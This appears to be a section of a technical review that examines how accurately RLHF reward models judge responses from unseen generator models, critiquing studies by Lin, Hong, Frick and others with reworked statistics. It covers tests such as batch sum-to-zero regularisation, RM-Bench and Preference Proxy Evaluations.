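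Llama 3's responses, however, may not have differed much from the training responses. Ten of the 17 models in UltraFeedback's pool belong to the Llama series, including three sizes of Llama 2 Chat and other developers' models built on Llama, such as Vicuna and WizardLM. Both new generators count as unseen because neither wrote any training responses, but a model from a family absent from the pool, such as Qwen, would have been a harder test.

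The labels may also have been collected differently. In the original procedure, GPT-4 scored the four responses to a prompt together. Lin and colleagues describe their new labels as preferences between pairs and do not explain whether GPT-4 still saw four responses at once. This might matter because Cui and colleagues found that a reward model trained on overall scores that GPT-4 gave each response separately was about 3 points less accurate on WebGPT than one trained on scores from the joint procedure.

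Cui and colleagues also checked GPT-4's choices against those of three students on 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, about as often as the students agreed with each other (55% to 58%). Guessing would give 33%, because ties counted as a third option. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the three students 68.6% of the time. But GPT-4 labelled both the training and test data, so a reward model that learned GPT-4's biases, such as favouring long answers, would appear more accurate than it is.

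### Training a policy with each reward model

Lin and colleagues also checked whether the choice of reward model affects the policy it trains. They trained the instruction-tuned Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then ran two rounds of iterative DPO on prompts from Dong and colleagues' project. For each prompt, the policy generated eight responses and then trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. One run scored the responses with the explicit reward model and the other with the implicit one.

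They evaluated the policies on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares a policy's responses with GPT-4's. The win rates below are adjusted for length because judge models tend to favour longer responses.

| Reward model | Gemma-2B at the start | After DPO on UltraFeedback | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

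The explicit reward model raised the win rate by 3.8 points over the two rounds and the implicit one by 1.0. Lin and colleagues give no standard errors. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) reports standard errors of 0.1 to 0.5 points for length-adjusted win rates on the same benchmark, for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The final gap of 2.7 points is therefore probably too large to be evaluation noise. It could still partly reflect chance variation between training runs, because the table shows a single result for each reward model.

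Lin and colleagues conclude that the explicit reward model handles a changing policy and new prompts better than the implicit one. This is plausible, but the implicit model had another disadvantage. Its score is the log ratio between the DPO-trained policy and the reference model, and in the first round that same policy generated the responses. The implicit model therefore gave the highest scores to responses that DPO had already made more probable, and training on those scores mostly pushed the policy further in the same direction. The explicit model was trained separately, with its own weights, so it could rank responses differently from the policy. An implicit reward from a different DPO-trained model would have made a fairer comparison.

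This experiment also did not measure how accurate either reward model was on the policy's responses. The accuracies from the test on Llama 3 responses may not carry over, because here the policy and both reward models started from Gemma-2B.

### Was the problem the generator or the implicit reward?

In the Llama 3 test, the implicit model was less accurate than the explicit one. Some of that gap existed before the generator changed. These are the average accuracies over three training runs for reward models trained on UltraFeedback:

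| Base model | Explicit, on UltraFeedback | Implicit, on UltraFeedback | Explicit, on the five other datasets | Implicit, on the five other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 77.5% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 62.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 82.5% | 79.9% | 69.0% | 67.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 81.6% | 81.7% | 69.2% | 66.4% |

The Llama 3 test used Gemma-2B, whose implicit reward model was already 2.7 points behind the explicit one on UltraFeedback's own pairs. On the other datasets the gap was only slightly wider, at 3.6 points. With Gemma-7B it narrowed from 2.6 points to 1.3, and only Mistral-7B went from no gap to a gap. The implicit model would therefore probably have lost on Llama 3's responses even if they had not been especially hard to judge. To show that the new generator hurt the implicit model more than the explicit one, Lin and colleagues would have needed to report how much the gap grew.

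Implicit rewards may well be fragile, however. Im and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with DPO and measured how much the log-probability of each token changed. Most changes were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in a response was typically around −10. With a β of 0.03, one such token would lower the implicit reward by 0.3, about the same as if every token in a 200-token response had become 5% less probable. An unfamiliar generator may use more tokens to which the reference model assigns low probability, and a few of them could determine the score. Im and colleagues did not test this on new generators.

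They trace the problem to the Z(x) term that DPO leaves out. Without it, nothing keeps the probabilities of a pair near their starting level, so training can lower both the preferred and the rejected response and move probability to responses not in the data. To prevent this, they penalize changes to the pair's total probability, after adjusting for length. With this penalty, the accuracy of the implicit reward from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 74.7% to 77.2% on UltraFeedback and from 68.2% to 75.0% on HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, but fell from 59.6% to 58.7% on HH-RLHF. With OLMo-7B-SFT, accuracy rose on all three datasets, by 0.3 to 2.1 points. They also report results for Mistral-7B, but the 94.28% printed for UltraFeedback is identical to that model's win rate in another table and is probably a misprint.

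The 6.8-point rise on HelpSteer2 is more than twice the 2.8-point average gap between explicit and implicit reward models, but the other five changes are smaller than that gap. The implicit model's training method may therefore explain part of the gap. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, they prove that DPO and related methods regularise the policy suboptimally, which they attribute to replacing the reward with a ratio of probabilities.

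*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists strong generalisation to unfamiliar data as an advantage of separate reward models. Lin and colleagues' results support only a relative advantage, since an explicit model that gets 58.0% on HH-RLHF isn't generalising strongly.

Two additions to the Llama 3 test would have made it more informative about ordinary reward models. The researchers could have taken a model from UltraFeedback's pool, such as Llama 2 Chat, had it write both responses in each pair, and labelled the pairs with GPT-4 in the same way. Lower accuracy on Llama 3's pairs than on these would suggest that the new generator was responsible, though the gap could also arise because Llama 3's paired responses were closer in quality. The researchers could also have trained a reward model on labelled Llama 3 responses to find out how accurate a reward model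 could be on those pairs. Hong and colleagues later compared familiar and new generators, using several unseen models instead of one family.

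## Seventeen generators in training, four unseen ones in the test

Lin and colleagues tested reward models on one new family, Llama 3, which is related to more than half of the models in UltraFeedback's pool. Hong and colleagues used the same pool for training but chose four new generators from outside the Llama series. They also tested new prompts with and without new generators, so they could measure how much each change reduces accuracy. They attribute the drop in accuracy to the lengths of the reward model's internal vectors, and they propose a small addition to the training loss to control those lengths.

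### The four test sets

Hong and colleagues removed repeated prompts from UltraFeedback, along with prompts for which two of the four responses were identical. They put 51,200 of the remaining 62,282 prompts in the training set. For each training prompt, they drew two of the four responses at random as the training pair and kept the other two for testing. They held back the rest of the prompts entirely and give their number as 12,800, although 62,282 minus 51,200 is 11,082.

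| Test set | Prompts | Generators | Responses per prompt | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | the training prompts | the 17 in UltraFeedback's pool | 2 | pairwise accuracy |
| Prompt-disjoint | new | the 17 in UltraFeedback's pool | 4 | Kendall's tau |
| Response-disjoint | the training prompts | four unseen ones | 4 | Kendall's tau |
| Mutual-disjoint | new | four unseen ones | 4 | Kendall's tau |

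The new prompts also come from UltraFeedback, so they are unfamiliar only in that the reward model has not trained on them. This is a much milder change than prompt shift.

The four unseen generators are Google's Gemma-2-2B-It, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, Hugging Face's SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Hong and colleagues left out Llama models because many of the 17 training generators are Llama models or descend from them, and because some of the reward models start from Llama 3. They left out Qwen models because the other reward models start from Qwen2.5. A reward model might judge text from its own family more accurately, which would make the test too lenient.

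Hong and colleagues built the reward models in this experiment from Llama-3.2 (1B and 3B) and Qwen2.5 (1.5B and 3B). They first fine-tuned each model on UltraChat, a dataset of synthetic conversations, and then trained it as a reward model with four random seeds.

The gold labels come from ArmoRM, an existing reward model that Hong and colleagues chose because its training data covers a wide range of preferences and other researchers report that it is robust to several biases. ArmoRM also relabelled the training pairs, replacing GPT-4's original scores. Because ArmoRM always gives the same response the same score, its labels avoid the noise that made OpenAI's and Anthropic's results hard to interpret, and a perfect reward model could reach a tau of 1. But any mistakes ArmoRM makes on the new generators' responses count as correct.

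### New generators cost accuracy and new prompts barely do

Hong and colleagues report accuracy for the first test set and tau for the other three, which are not directly comparable. The tau of 0.59 on the last set means that the reward model and ArmoRM order about 79% of pairs the same way, so the drop from the first set's accuracy of 0.85 is smaller than it appears. The table below gives all four results as the share of pairs in agreement, with the published tau in brackets, for reward models trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

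| Reward model | Old prompts, old generators | New prompts, old generators | Old prompts, new generators | New prompts, new generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 81.3% | 80.8% (0.616) | 75.6% (0.512) | 75.3% (0.507) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 84.2% | 84.2% (0.684) | 78.0% (0.560) | 77.8% (0.557) |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 84.8% | 84.0% (0.679) | 81.0% (0.620) | 80.5% (0.609) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 85.0% | 85.3% (0.705) | 79.6% (0.592) | 79.4% (0.587) |

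The third and fifth columns are the most useful to compare because they have the same prompts and differ only in the generators. For the Qwen2.5 3B reward model, tau falls from 0.705 to 0.587, which means it ranks about 79% of pairs correctly instead of about 85%, and gets about 40% more pairs wrong. The other three reward models lose between 3.5 and 6.3 points.

With the old generators, the reward models are at most 0.8 points less accurate on new prompts than on training prompts, and with the new generators at most 0.5 points less accurate. A developer who tests a reward model on held-out prompts from the same dataset would therefore see almost none of the drop in accuracy that new generators cause.

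Such a test could also lead the developer to pick the wrong reward model. Qwen2.5 3B is slightly better than Llama-3.2 3B on the old generators but about a point worse on the new ones.

### How much of the drop comes from harder pairs

The new generators are all instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, so their responses are probably closer in quality, and therefore harder to rank, than those from UltraFeedback's mixed pool.

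A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose the reward model's score equals the gold score plus a random error, and that both are normally distributed. If the gold scores of the responses to a prompt have standard deviation g and the errors have standard deviation s, then

tau = (2/π) · arctan(g / s)

A tau of 0.705 corresponds to g/s = 2.0, and a tau of 0.587 to g/s = 1.32. If the gold scores on the new generators' responses were spread about a third less widely, tau would fall from 0.705 to 0.587 even if the reward model's errors were no larger.

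However, all four reward models judged the same responses with the same gold scores, so g is the same for all of them. To explain the whole drop, g would have to be 22% smaller for Llama-3.2 3B, 34% smaller for Qwen2.5 3B and 35% smaller for Qwen2.5 1.5B. If 22% is right, Qwen2.5 3B's tau would have fallen only to about 0.64, and the remaining drop of 0.05 must come from larger errors on the new generators' responses. On this rough model, at least two-fifths of that reward model's loss is a failure to generalise. The rest could come from either a smaller g or a failure to generalise. Hong and colleagues could settle the question by publishing the spread of ArmoRM's scores on the old and new responses, or by training a reward model on labelled responses from the four new generators.

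A reward model could lose accuracy on new generators because it learned to recognise the old ones. GPT-4's answers usually beat Alpaca's, so a reward model that can tell which model wrote a response gets many UltraFeedback pairs right without judging the content. This works equally well on new prompts, which would explain why accuracy drops so little on them. It fails on generators whose typical quality the reward model had no chance to learn. Hong and colleagues did not check how high tau would be for a reward model that knew only each generator's average gold score.

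The paper concludes that preference datasets need responses from diverse language models. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly, because every reward model learned from the same 17 generators. A direct test would require training reward models on responses from different numbers of generators and evaluating them on the same unseen ones.

The experiment also doesn't show which property of the new generators matters. They differ from the pool in family, size, training data and release date, and Hong and colleagues report one tau for the four together. A test of size alone would use several sizes of model from one series, trained in the same way. To isolate training stage, the test would compare checkpoints of one model before and after its preference training. A gold reward model could easily label the responses for both tests. The earlier evidence on size, from Gao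 and colleagues' two policies and Anthropic's small ones, concerns how well policies improve, not how accurately a reward model orders their responses.

### The proposed cause

Hong and colleagues start from the last step of the reward model, where the score is the dot product of the weights w and the activations h(x, y), also called the hidden state. A dot product is the product of the two vectors' lengths, or norms, and the cosine of the angle ψ between them:

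r(x, y) = ‖w‖ · ‖h(x, y)‖ · cos ψ

The difference between the scores in a pair has the same form, with h⁺ and h⁻ for the hidden states of the better and worse responses:

r⁺ − r⁻ = ‖w‖ · ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖ · cos ψ′

where ψ′ is the angle between w and the difference h⁺ − h⁻.

Training lowers the Bradley–Terry loss by making this difference larger, and it could do so through any of the three factors. The first factor hardly moves. Developers usually initialise w so that its length is about 1, and Hong and colleagues found it within about 2% of 1 after training. The gradient for w has length

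σ(−(r⁺ − r⁻)) · ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

At the start of training, the second part is small because the hidden states of a pretrained language model lie close together. Later, the first part is small because the reward model already scores most of the better responses higher than the worse ones. So the gradient never stays large for long.

Training can therefore lower the loss by lengthening h⁺ − h⁻ or by turning it towards w. The loss is 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2 points and 0.02 when it leads by 4, so training continues to stretch the difference for pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly. Hong and colleagues tracked ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖ while training Qwen2.5 3B and Llama-3.2 3B reward models. Its average and spread both rose throughout, and the tail of pairs with very large differences grew longer.

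They compare this to overconfident classifiers, whose outputs grow so large during training that they give probabilities near 0 or 1 to predictions that are often wrong on new data. They hypothesize that the norms ‖h(x, y)‖ become too widely spread, so that some responses get extreme scores because their hidden states have large norms. They also found that the norms under the ordinary loss fall in different ranges for the training data and the test sets.

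The first part of this argument is sound, but the link to accuracy on new generators is weaker. If training doubled the length of every hidden state, every score would double, but the order of the responses, and so Kendall's tau, would stay the same. Uneven norms can change the order, but the published charts suggest that the norms vary little. The chart's axis runs from 174 to 186 for the Qwen model and from 90.75 to 92.75 for the Llama model. At a fixed angle, the score is proportional to the norm, so these differences would change a score by at most about 7% in the Qwen model and 2% in the Llama model. That would reorder only pairs with very similar scores. The charts may understate the differences if they show averages over many responses. Otherwise, the order must depend mostly on the angles, and the spread of the norms could be a symptom of overfitting.

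Hong and colleagues test the hypothesis indirectly by training reward models with three other losses:

- A hinge loss, max(0, m − (r⁺ − r⁻)), which stops pushing once the better response leads by m points. It limits the growth of the difference.
- A normalised loss, which divides the difference by √((r⁺)² + (r⁻)²) before applying the Bradley–Terry formula. It removes the effect of the scores' size.
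- A loss that adds −log σ(r⁺) − log σ(−r⁻) to the Bradley–Terry loss. It pushes the better response's score up and the worse one's down separately, which should increase the growth.

Hong and colleagues predicted that the last of these would do worse than the ordinary loss, and it did, for all four reward models on all four test sets. For Qwen2.5 3B, for example, tau on new prompts and new generators was 0.556, against 0.587 for the ordinary loss. The hinge loss gave mixed results on the new generators. It was slightly better than the ordinary loss for both Llama models, by at most 0.007, and slightly worse for both Qwen models. The normalised loss was the worst everywhere. Its tau for Qwen2.5 1.5B on old prompts and new generators was 0.450, against 0.560 for the ordinary loss. They conclude that the size of the scores carries useful information and that training should restrain it gently.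 The normalised loss's poor results could also mean, more simply, that the size of the scores was never the main problem.

### A penalty on the average score

The gentle restraint they propose is batch sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR). A batch is the set of pairs that the training algorithm processes before each update, here 128 pairs. BSR adds the square of the batch's average score to the loss:

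loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ · m², where m = (sum of all scores in the batch) / (2 × number of pairs)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty and is 0.001 in the experiments on the four test sets. In a summary for general readers, Hong and colleagues explain that balancing the scores around zero prevents extreme scores and makes the internal features vary less.

The penalty depends only on a batch's average score, so it does not by itself prevent extreme scores. A batch of two pairs, one scored 10 and −10 and the other 0.5 and −0.5, has an average of zero and gets no penalty. A batch with the scores 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9 has an average of 1 and gets a penalty of λ, although its scores are nearly equal. The penalty restricts where the scores are centred, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not determine.

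The gradient leads to the same conclusion. The derivative of m² with respect to one score is m divided by the number of pairs, which is the same for every response in the batch. The penalty therefore pushes both scores in a pair equally and does not directly change the difference between them. The paper prints a different gradient, in which each response's own score replaces m. That gradient would push hardest on extreme scores, as the argument requires, but it comes from penalizing the average of the squared scores, so it is inconsistent with the paper's formula for the penalty.

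The penalty could still reduce the spread indirectly. Each batch is a random sample, so its average varies, and the expected value of m² is

E[m²] = μ² + V / |B|

where μ is the reward model's overall average score, V is the variance of the pairs' average scores, and |B| is the number of pairs. With 128 pairs and λ = 0.001, the weight on V is about 8 millionths, which is too small to matter much. It would be larger if the software calculated the penalty separately on each processor's share of the batch.

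The evidence that BSR reduces the spread of the norms therefore comes from measurements. In Hong and colleagues' charts, the norms vary much less with BSR than without it, and they stay in the same range on all four test sets. The loss with separate terms for the two responses also discourages scores from drifting far from zero, but it made the reward models worse, so centring the scores is probably not enough to explain the benefit.

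The next table shows what the penalty did to tau on new prompts.

| Reward model | Old generators, ordinary loss | Old generators, with BSR | New generators, ordinary loss | New generators, with BSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.616 | 0.620 | 0.507 | 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.684 | 0.685 | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.679 | 0.702 | 0.609 | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.587 | 0.611 |

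BSR raised tau in every row, by an average of 0.011 on the old generators and 0.015 on the new ones. The gain on the new generators amounts to less than one more correctly ordered pair in a hundred. The gap between old and new generators narrowed only from 0.106 to 0.102, so almost all of the loss from new generators remained. Hong and colleagues point out that the benefit grew with model size within each family, which would make BSR more useful for the larger reward models that developers use in practice.

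Some of these differences may be noise. Hong and colleagues trained with four seeds but give no standard errors. With BSR, Qwen2.5 3B's tau on the new generators is 0.599 for the training prompts and 0.611 for new prompts. There is no obvious reason unfamiliar prompts should help, and the difference is about as large as the average gain from BSR.

### Other ways to limit overconfidence

If the growing score difference is the problem, a penalty on the difference itself would be a more direct remedy. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, arrive at one by a different route. Their reward model is generative: it reads both responses and predicts the token "A" or "B" for the better one. They train it with label smoothing, which treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε instead of 1. With d for the difference between the model's internal scores for "A" and "B", the loss becomes

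−log σ(d) + ε · d

The label-smoothed loss is the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty that grows with d, the difference between the two responses' rewards. It reaches its minimum at d = log((1 − ε)/ε), so with ε = 0.1 the loss rises once d exceeds about 2.2. They found that label smoothing was critical to their results.

They also compared ordinary and generative reward models trained on the same data, a large mixture of preference datasets called Unified-Feedback. The ordinary models were more accurate on 1,000 test samples from that mixture, while the generative models were more accurate on 3,000 samples from RewardBench. RewardBench differs from the mixture in its prompts, labels and generators, so this result does not show whether generative reward models handle new generators better.

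Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, give another reason why a growing score difference need not mean better generalisation. They split the difference into a part that depends only on the two responses and a part that depends on the prompt. Ordinary training can increase only the first part, for example by teaching the model to prefer longer or more heavily formatted text regardless of the prompt. This seems relevant to new generators, since length and formatting vary between language models. Their experiments use one dataset in which 80% of the preferred responses are longer and another with adversarial prompts, but they don't test unseen generators.

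*reWordBench* (2025) measures how much accuracy reward models lose when their inputs are transformed, and proposes an extra loss term that trains the model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. Reward models trained with this term lost less accuracy, and strengthening the term also helped with a transformation very unlike paraphrasing. It did not help on safety questions, presumably because the training data, HelpSteer2, contains no explicit safety examples. Unlike BSR, this method directly targets the score's sensitivity to style, but a new generator's responses also differ in content.

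The evidence for penalties that centre the scores is mixed. *BaseReward* (2025), on a reward model for images and text, tested a penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. This is stricter than BSR, which balances the scores only across the batch. After trying strengths from 0 to 0.1, the paper left the penalty out of its default training.

### Training a policy against each reward model

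Hong and colleagues next used the two Qwen2.5 3B reward models, one trained with the ordinary loss and one with BSR, to train a policy. The policy started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose model family is not in UltraFeedback's pool. They trained it with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which samples several responses to each prompt, in this case two, and compares each one's score with the average of the others. ArmoRM scored the policy at intervals, as the gold reward model did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

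Both policies' gold scores rose, mostly in the first half of training. In the second half, the gold score levelled off for the policy trained with the ordinary reward model but kept rising for the one trained with BSR. The difference was small compared with the earlier gains, since the chart for the second half covers only 0.85 to 1 on a normalised scale. The ordinary model's policy also moved quickly to a KL divergence of around 7.5 from its starting point before its reward climbed steadily. With BSR, the reward rose smoothly as the policy diverged.

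This comparison includes only one policy for each reward model and measures average gold scores. It does not measure how often either reward model ranked two of the policy's responses correctly, or whether that changed during training. Centring the scores cannot explain the difference, because with two responses per prompt, RLOO uses each response's score minus the other's, so any constant added to all scores cancels out. If BSR helped, it must have done so by changing how the reward model compares responses.

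### Larger reward models: effective rank and RM-Bench

For a test closer to practice, Hong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 reward model with BSR on 80,000 high-quality synthetic pairs collected by Skywork, an AI company. They had no gold reward model for this data. They compared their model with one that Skywork had already released, which was trained without BSR. The two models may also differ in other training choices, so the results below isolate the effect of BSR less cleanly than those for the smaller models.

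They first compared the models' effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a set of hidden states uses. To calculate it, they collect the hidden states for a dataset in a matrix, find its singular values (the amount of variation along each direction), divide them by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and take

effective rank = exp(−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Three singular values with shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give about 1.9, because one direction dominates.

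| Reward model | Effective rank on training data | Effective rank on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork's released model | 23.3 | 33.8 |
| With BSR | 33.5 | 33.6 |

Hong and colleagues interpret the increase from 23.3 to 33.8 as a sign of overfitting, with Skywork's model compressing its training data into fewer directions than it needs for unfamiliar data. That may be right, but the two models have practically the same effective rank on the unfamiliar data. They differ in how they represent the training data, and other differences in training could also cause this.

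RM-Bench, the source of the unfamiliar data, is a static benchmark that tests whether a reward model can see past style. In its easy pairs, the better response also has the more elaborate style, with more detail and formatting. In its hard pairs, the worse response does. In normal pairs the styles match. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Reward model | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
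| Skywork's released model | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| BSR, λ = 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| BSR, λ = 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| BSR, λ = 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

With the strongest penalty, hard accuracy is 7.9 points higher than for Skywork's model, easy accuracy is 6.5 points lower and normal accuracy is 1.5 points lower. Overall accuracy, the average of the three, is unchanged. The reward model seems to rely less on elaborate style, which helps when style is misleading and hurts when style points to the better answer. It has not become better at judging content, or accuracy on normal pairs would have risen. Hong and colleagues summarise the result as a gain of more than 5% on complex preference prediction tasks, which describes only the hard pairs.

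RM-Bench found that hard accuracy predicts the performance of the policy trained with the reward model better than the other measures do, while easy accuracy hardly predicts it at all. This is a reason to care more about hard accuracy. A weaker preference for elaborate style would also help when a new generator formats its answers differently from those in the training data. But RM-Bench varies style on purpose, and a change of generator brings other differences too, so hard accuracy is only loosely related to the drop on the four unseen generators.

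Finally, they trained another Qwen2.5-1.5B policy against each 8-billion-parameter reward model and tested the policies on AlpacaEval with the adjustment for length. For BSR, they used λ = 0.001 as a compromise between hard and easy pairs.

| Policy | Average response length | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Trained with Skywork's released model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
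| Trained with the BSR model | 1,337 | 9.02% |

Their abstract reports a 7% increase in win rate, which is a relative increase from 8.41% to 9.02%, or 0.6 percentage points. Given the standard errors that Im and colleagues found on the same benchmark, a difference of this size could be partly chance. The change in length is much larger. The BSR policy's responses are about 40% shorter than those of either other policy, which fits the RM-Bench results for a reward model that relies less on elaborate style.

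## Many answers from one model, labelled by correctness

On test sets that mix generators, like those of Hong and colleagues, a reward model can get many pairs right by recognising the better generator. This shortcut doesn't help during training, when the same policy writes every response to a prompt. Researchers can rule it out by sampling many answers from one model. If the question has a checkable answer, a program can gold-label each answer as correct or incorrect at almost no cost.

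### The two parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a static benchmark with a human-preference part and a correctness part.

The human-preference part contains 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 models, with users' votes from Chatbot Arena. Frick and colleagues sampled the pairs so that each model would appear about equally often. They favoured models that had already had preference training because they expected those models' answers to be harder to judge.

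The correctness part holds 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, or 81,760 answers. The prompts come from five tests that a program can mark: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short Python programs) and IFEval (instructions such as formatting rules). Four models wrote the answers: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Each model answered up to 500 prompts per test, each prompt 32 times. Frick and colleagues dropped the prompts that a model always got right or always got wrong, and most of those with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct answers. They then kept up to 128 prompts per model and test.

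The correctness part is closer to how reward models are used, because one model writes all the answers to a prompt. The answers share a style and often most of their content, and the wrong ones contain mistakes the model naturally makes. Selecting the best of 32 answers also shifts the distribution of responses by a realistic amount. The formula from Gao and colleagues gives a KL divergence of log 32 − 31/32 ≈ 2.5, which Frick and colleagues describe as similar to the shift in PPO training. Some policies from OpenAI and from Hong and colleagues shifted much further.

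A shorter account of the benchmark, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, presents the correctness part as a test of resistance to reward hacking, meaning the exploitation of a reward model's errors. It tests this only in part. An overrated wrong answer is more likely to appear among 32 answers, but none of the four generators learned to produce such answers by training against the reward model under test.

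The correctness labels also remove the bias towards longer answers found in people's votes. Frick and colleagues included a baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, that favours longer answers. It picks the answer users preferred in 59.8% of the human-preference pairs, more often than five of the trained reward models do, including Nvidia's very large Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. On pairs of one correct and one wrong answer from the same generator, the baseline's accuracy averages 46%, which is below chance and below every trained reward model. The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, gets 69%.

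A reward model can rank generators well even if it often misjudges individual pairs of answers. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has the lowest accuracy of all on the human-preference pairs, at 56.6%. But when Frick and colleagues used its choices to rank the 20 generators, the result had a Kendall's tau of 0.84 with the users' ranking, the highest of any trained reward model. Each generator appears in about 1,600 pairs, so errors on single pairs mostly average out. Training a policy depends on the reward model judging single pairs correctly, and Frick and colleagues found that pairwise accuracy predicted the quality of trained policies far better than agreement on the generator ranking did.

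### Eight answers, three of them correct

Pairwise accuracy can still miss the errors that matter most in best-of-N sampling. Suppose a model writes eight answers to one question, of which three are correct (C) and five are wrong (W). Two reward models rank them from highest score to lowest:

- Ranking A: C W C W W C W W
- Ranking B: W C C C W W W W

There are 3 × 5 = 15 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. In ranking A, the first correct answer is above all five wrong ones, the second is above four and the third is above two, so 11 pairs (73%) are in the right order. In ranking B, each correct answer is above four wrong ones, so 12 pairs (80%) are in the right order. Reward model B therefore has the higher pairwise accuracy, but a developer who keeps only the top answer of the eight gets a correct answer with reward model A and a wrong one with B.

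The two reward models also differ when the developer samples fewer answers. The table shows how often each model's top choice is correct if the developer draws some of the eight answers at random.

| Answers drawn | At least one is correct | A picks a correct answer | B picks a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 64.3% | 50.0% | 53.6% |
| 3 | 82.1% | 57.1% | 55.4% |
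| 4 | 92.9% | 64.3% | 48.6% |
| 6 | 100% | 78.6% | 25.0% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Reward model B is better when choosing between two answers, which is the only case that pairwise accuracy measures. Its results are best with three answers and get worse with more, because a larger sample is more likely to include the one wrong answer that it ranks above all the others. This is a small-scale example of the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

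PPE reports this curve for up to 32 answers and summarises it by its highest point, its end point and a loss. The loss is the average squared difference in correctness between the chosen answer and the best one available. Since an answer is either correct (1) or wrong (0), the loss equals the share of draws in which the reward model chose a wrong answer when a correct one was available, averaged over the different numbers of answers.

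### Results for each of the four generators

PPE also reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for each generator. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. For answers to a single prompt, it equals pairwise accuracy on correct–wrong pairs, which is 0.73 for ranking A and 0.80 for ranking B. Before computing the AUC, Frick and colleagues rescaled the scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1, which makes scores for different prompts roughly comparable.

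The table shows six of the 13 trained reward models, the average of all 13, and the baseline that prefers longer answers. The figures are averages over the five tests.

| Reward model | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.674 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.639 | 0.658 | 0.586 | 0.561 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.657 | 0.655 | 0.573 | 0.569 |
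| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.655 | 0.616 | 0.577 | 0.591 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.628 | 0.583 | 0.574 | 0.650 |
| Starling-RM-7B-Alpha | 0.544 | 0.525 | 0.499 | 0.475 |
| Average of 13 reward models | 0.623 | 0.616 | 0.571 | 0.576 |
| Prefers longer answers | 0.515 | 0.487 | 0.491 | 0.433 |

Every reward model has its lowest AUC on GPT-4o-mini or Claude 3 Haiku. The average AUC is about 4 to 5 points lower on these two than on Gemma and Llama. Best-of-N selection also declines more on these two. Averaged over the 13 reward models, the share of correct choices with 32 answers is below its peak by 3.2 points for Gemma, 3.6 for Llama, 4.7 for GPT-4o-mini and 5.7 for Haiku. The largest individual drops are on Haiku's answers. With InternLM2-7B-Reward, for example, the share falls from a peak of 56.5% to 46.2%.

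Frick and colleagues drew and filtered the prompts separately for each generator, so the four columns use different questions. The filter removes easy questions that a strong generator answers correctly nearly every time. The questions left for GPT-4o-mini are therefore probably harder than those left for Llama-3-8B, and a reward model may be worse at judging answers to harder questions, whichever model writes them. So the lower accuracy on GPT-4o-mini and Haiku doesn't show that their writing is unfamiliar to reward models. A cleaner comparison would use only the questions that passed the filter for all four generators.

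Harder questions should lower every reward model's AUC, but the drops are very uneven. Of the 13 trained reward models, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward ranks second on Llama's answers and tenth on Haiku's, while Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B ranks tenth on Llama's and second on Haiku's. Each AUC comes from about 640 prompts with 32 answers each, so differences of 7 to 10 points are unlikely to be noise. A developer who chose between these two reward models by their AUC on Llama's answers would pick the worse one for a policy that resembles Haiku.

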